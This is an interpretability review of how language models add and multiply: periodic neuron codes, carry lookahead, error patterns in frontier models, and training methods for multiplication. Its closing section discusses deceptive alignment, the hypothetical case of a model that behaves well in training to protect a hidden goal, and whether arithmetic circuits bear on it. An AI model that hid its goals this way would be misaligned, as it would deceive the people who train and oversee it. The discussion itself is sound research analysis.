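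### How three rules can make a circle

A neuron that responds to sums with a certain remainder looks like a heuristic when we examine it alone, but it and other neurons can each contribute one term to a calculation that works for every sum.

Suppose that three neurons write to a circle of period 5, where a sum $s$ belongs at the angle $\theta = 72° \times s$. Each neuron has a preferred angle $\varphi$ of 0, 120 or 240 degrees. Its activation is $\cos(\theta-\varphi)$, and it writes in the direction of $\varphi$. Their combined output is

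$$\sum_{\varphi}\cos(\theta-\varphi)\,(\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi)=\tfrac32\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

which always points to the right place on the circle. These are the activations:

| Remainder of the sum | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 120° | Neuron at 240° | Combined direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.669 | −0.978 | 72° |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.914 | −0.105 | 144° |
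| 3 | −0.809 | −0.105 | 0.914 | 216° |
| 4 | 0.309 | −0.978 | 0.669 | 288° |

The neurons' activations would pass the test for three separate rules, one each for sums that leave a remainder of 0, 2 and 3. No neuron would pass the test for a remainder of 1 or 4. The group represents sums with those remainders just as well as the others, but a list of the rules would suggest that the model can't handle them.

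We can tell the two cases apart by removing a neuron. In a table of separate rules, losing the rule for a remainder of 2 would affect only sums with that remainder. In the example, losing the neuron at 120 degrees turns the combined direction by 4 to 29 degrees, depending on the remainder, so every sum becomes a little less certain. Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for a rule at once and compared problems that satisfied the rule with problems that didn't. They did not test whether neurons with different remainders act as a group.

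Feucht and colleagues did examine groups, and found that the addition neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B combine by period in roughly this way. They cite Nikankin and colleagues' work as one earlier example of neurons that fall into clusters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also finds neurons for the last digit, the tens digit and the parity of a sum in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It notes that Nikankin and colleagues had found the same features, and treats them as parts of one circuit.

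The number of rules also depends on how researchers divide up the computation. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the same selection method to three dictionaries for that layer and finds 50, 48 and 87 features, which respond at the same periods. A long list of rules is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an algorithm.

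### What the two sides disagree about

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic number codes. They describe the Fourier features reported by Zhou and colleagues as part of a more complex mechanism, in which many rules rely on those features and on others. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B look unlike any they had seen in GPT-J. They take this as further evidence that Llama uses a modified algorithm.

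Some of the rules don't fit a circle well. One neuron responds to answers in a single range, from 150 to 180, and another responds when the inputs are identical, which depends on their difference. The circular account is therefore incomplete, at least for subtraction.

The two teams also tested GPT-J under very different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told the model to output only a number, and it got 80.5 per cent of sums right. It had done much worse when they first tried the bare sum. Nikankin and colleagues used the bare sum with numbers up to 300, and the model got 23 per cent right. They excluded the wrong answers from most of their experiments, but the model may still have used different methods in the two settings.

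### Signs of a single algorithm

To count as one algorithm, a mechanism should apply the same rule over its whole range and work on new tasks that need the same calculation, and we should be able to predict where it fails. It doesn't have to be correct on every input, since an algorithm can have bugs.

GPT-J's helix does well on the first test for numbers below 100, because a formula fitted to some of them also works for the rest. But the model's representation changes abruptly at 100, so the same formula may not work for larger numbers.

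The evidence for reuse is stronger. Llama 3.1 8B adds months and hours with the neurons it uses for plain sums, and Haiku's lookup-table features also help it predict the years of journal volumes. Nikankin and colleagues emphasise the differences between operations, but some reuse appears in their data too. They found that, on average, two operations share 54 per cent of the neurons that at least one of them uses. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap have about 2,240 in common, or 70 per cent of each set. Some of the shared neurons may simply help the model output a number of any kind.

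Some failures are predictable. For example, GPT-J's answers are sometimes off by exactly ten, which fits its periodic number code. The mistakes models make on longer sums provide a more detailed test.

### Looking one column ahead

People add from right to left so that they know each carry before they need it, but many language models have to write the leftmost digit first. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model must already have accounted for the carry from 7 + 5 and the second carry it causes in the tens column.

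Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. They studied Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models, which write one digit at a time, as well as Llama 3. If $t$ is the sum of the digits in the next column, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that could come into that column from the right, their rule chooses at random between

$$\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor\quad\text{and}\quad\left\lfloor\frac{t+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

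where the brackets mean rounding down. For 147 + 293, the tens column gives 13, and the carry is 1 whatever happens in the units. For 147 + 255, the tens column gives 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1, and the rule has to guess.

With two numbers, 9 is the only column sum that causes this problem. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so 7, 8, 17, 18, 19 and several other sums cause it too. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time for two numbers and 87.8 per cent for four. They treat every column sum as equally likely, although 9 is the most common sum of two random digits. Weighting each sum by how often it occurs gives 95 and 85 per cent.

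The models' accuracy on the first digit fell as the sums included more numbers, and stayed close to the predicted limit or below it. On sums of two numbers, Gemma 2 2B got 92.2 per cent of first digits right, Mistral 94.0 per cent and Gemma 2 9B 98.8 per cent. Gemma 2 9B's score is above the limit by either calculation. With eight or more numbers, the models did worse than the rule predicts.

A causal experiment in Gemma 2 9B supports the idea that the next column supplies the carry. The researchers ran the model on 347 + 231, which has no carry, and replaced the activations of neurons that help compute the tens digit with their activations from 347 + 482, which has one. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, while the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

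Llama 3 writes three digits at once, so the researchers had it add six-digit numbers, whose sums it has to write in two parts. It could handle a carry that started in the column just after the break, but often failed when the carry started one column further right, as in 111,382 + 111,634. The 70-billion-parameter version had the same weakness.

The limit can't be as strict as the rule implies, though. The researchers made two sets of 100 sums in which the tens digits add up to 9, one where the units produce a carry and one where they don't. A model that had information only about the tens digits couldn't tell the sets apart, so any tendency to guess one way would raise its accuracy on one set and lower it equally on the other. Apart from luck, its two accuracies couldn't add up to more than 100 per cent. But Mistral got the whole answer right on 77 per cent of one set and 71 per cent of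 the other, and Gemma 2 9B on 94 and 80 per cent. Both models must have had some information about the units.

Wen and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the carry as a discrete value, and their noisy, continuous estimate fits these results better. In 147 + 255, the last two columns add up to 102, or 1.02 hundreds, while in 256 + 142 they add up to 98, or 0.98 hundreds. Both estimates are so close to 1 that a little noise could produce the wrong carry, but the model should still do better than guessing.

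Baeumel and colleagues call one-column lookahead a heuristic, but they use the word differently from Nikankin and colleagues. One-column lookahead is a shortcut that applies to every column of every sum and fails in predictable cases. By the three tests above, it resembles a single, imperfect algorithm more than a collection of narrow rules.

### Longer numbers in models from 2025

Much stronger models also make errors in the same borderline cases. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested do badly at adding two numbers when the numbers are long enough. Most errors are of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways and adds digits from different columns. In a close carry error, the model carries when the digits of a column add up to 9, or doesn't carry when they add up to 10.

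| Model | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |

Close carry errors are largely consistent with each close carry going wrong independently with probability $p$. A sum with $n$ close carries then comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 2 per cent, the language model would get 82 per cent of sums with ten close carries right, and 55 per cent of those with thirty.

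We would expect this pattern if a model repeated one slightly unreliable procedure in every column. However, we can't identify the procedure from error counts, and more than a third of GPT-5's errors were of other kinds. Misalignments often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, possibly because of how the tokenizer groups digits.

The detailed circuits come from older models. Researchers have studied addition by examining individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models, and dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The studies of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 12B focus on activations near the end of the network. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with a separate token for each digit might lead to different conclusions, because the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

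### Multiplication

Multiplication looks less like a single mechanism than addition does. In tests by Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 84 per cent of products and 97 per cent of sums right, and it needed 20 attention heads for multiplication compared with 6 for addition. Juan and colleagues left multiplication out of their main comparisons because its causal organisation is spread out and changes from layer to layer. Their probes detected the rough size of the product first and could read the exact product only around layer 35.

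Training can produce a more orderly method. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that gradually removes written intermediate steps from the training examples. Only the model trained with the second method learned to multiply numbers with several digits. Its attention heads compute products of pairs of digits, store them at earlier tokens and retrieve them to compute later digits of the answer. The model represents the digits with Fourier features.

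Ordinary fine-tuning also worked once the researchers added a second training objective, which required that a linear probe could read the running sum from the activations. A fairly small change to training was enough in this case, although Nikankin and colleagues had suggested that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes another transformer trained on multiplication, which represents the carry on a ring. It proposes tracking the ring during training to see whether it forms before the model solves the harder columns. If it did, that would be evidence that the ring makes the solution possible.

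### Heuristics and hidden goals

The same question comes up in debates about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model has a goal of its own and behaves well during training to protect it. One argument against this is that trained networks are only bundles of heuristics, with no unified goal to hide. Nikankin and colleagues' results seem to support that argument, and their paper cites similar findings about the board-game model OthelloGPT. But the arithmetic circuits are a poor basis for such a general claim, because Llama 3.1 8B reuses a compact mechanism for several kinds of question, and neurons that look like separate rules can add up to a general calculation.

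That reply doesn't make deceptive alignment likely. The circuits add two numbers or compare a count with a limit, and some of them rely on rough shortcuts, such as Haiku's use of an average token length. Nothing in them represents an outcome the model is trying to bring about, or searches for actions that would achieve one. A model could have many such reusable circuits without having any goals, and it could also have goals that studies of addition and line breaks would never reveal.
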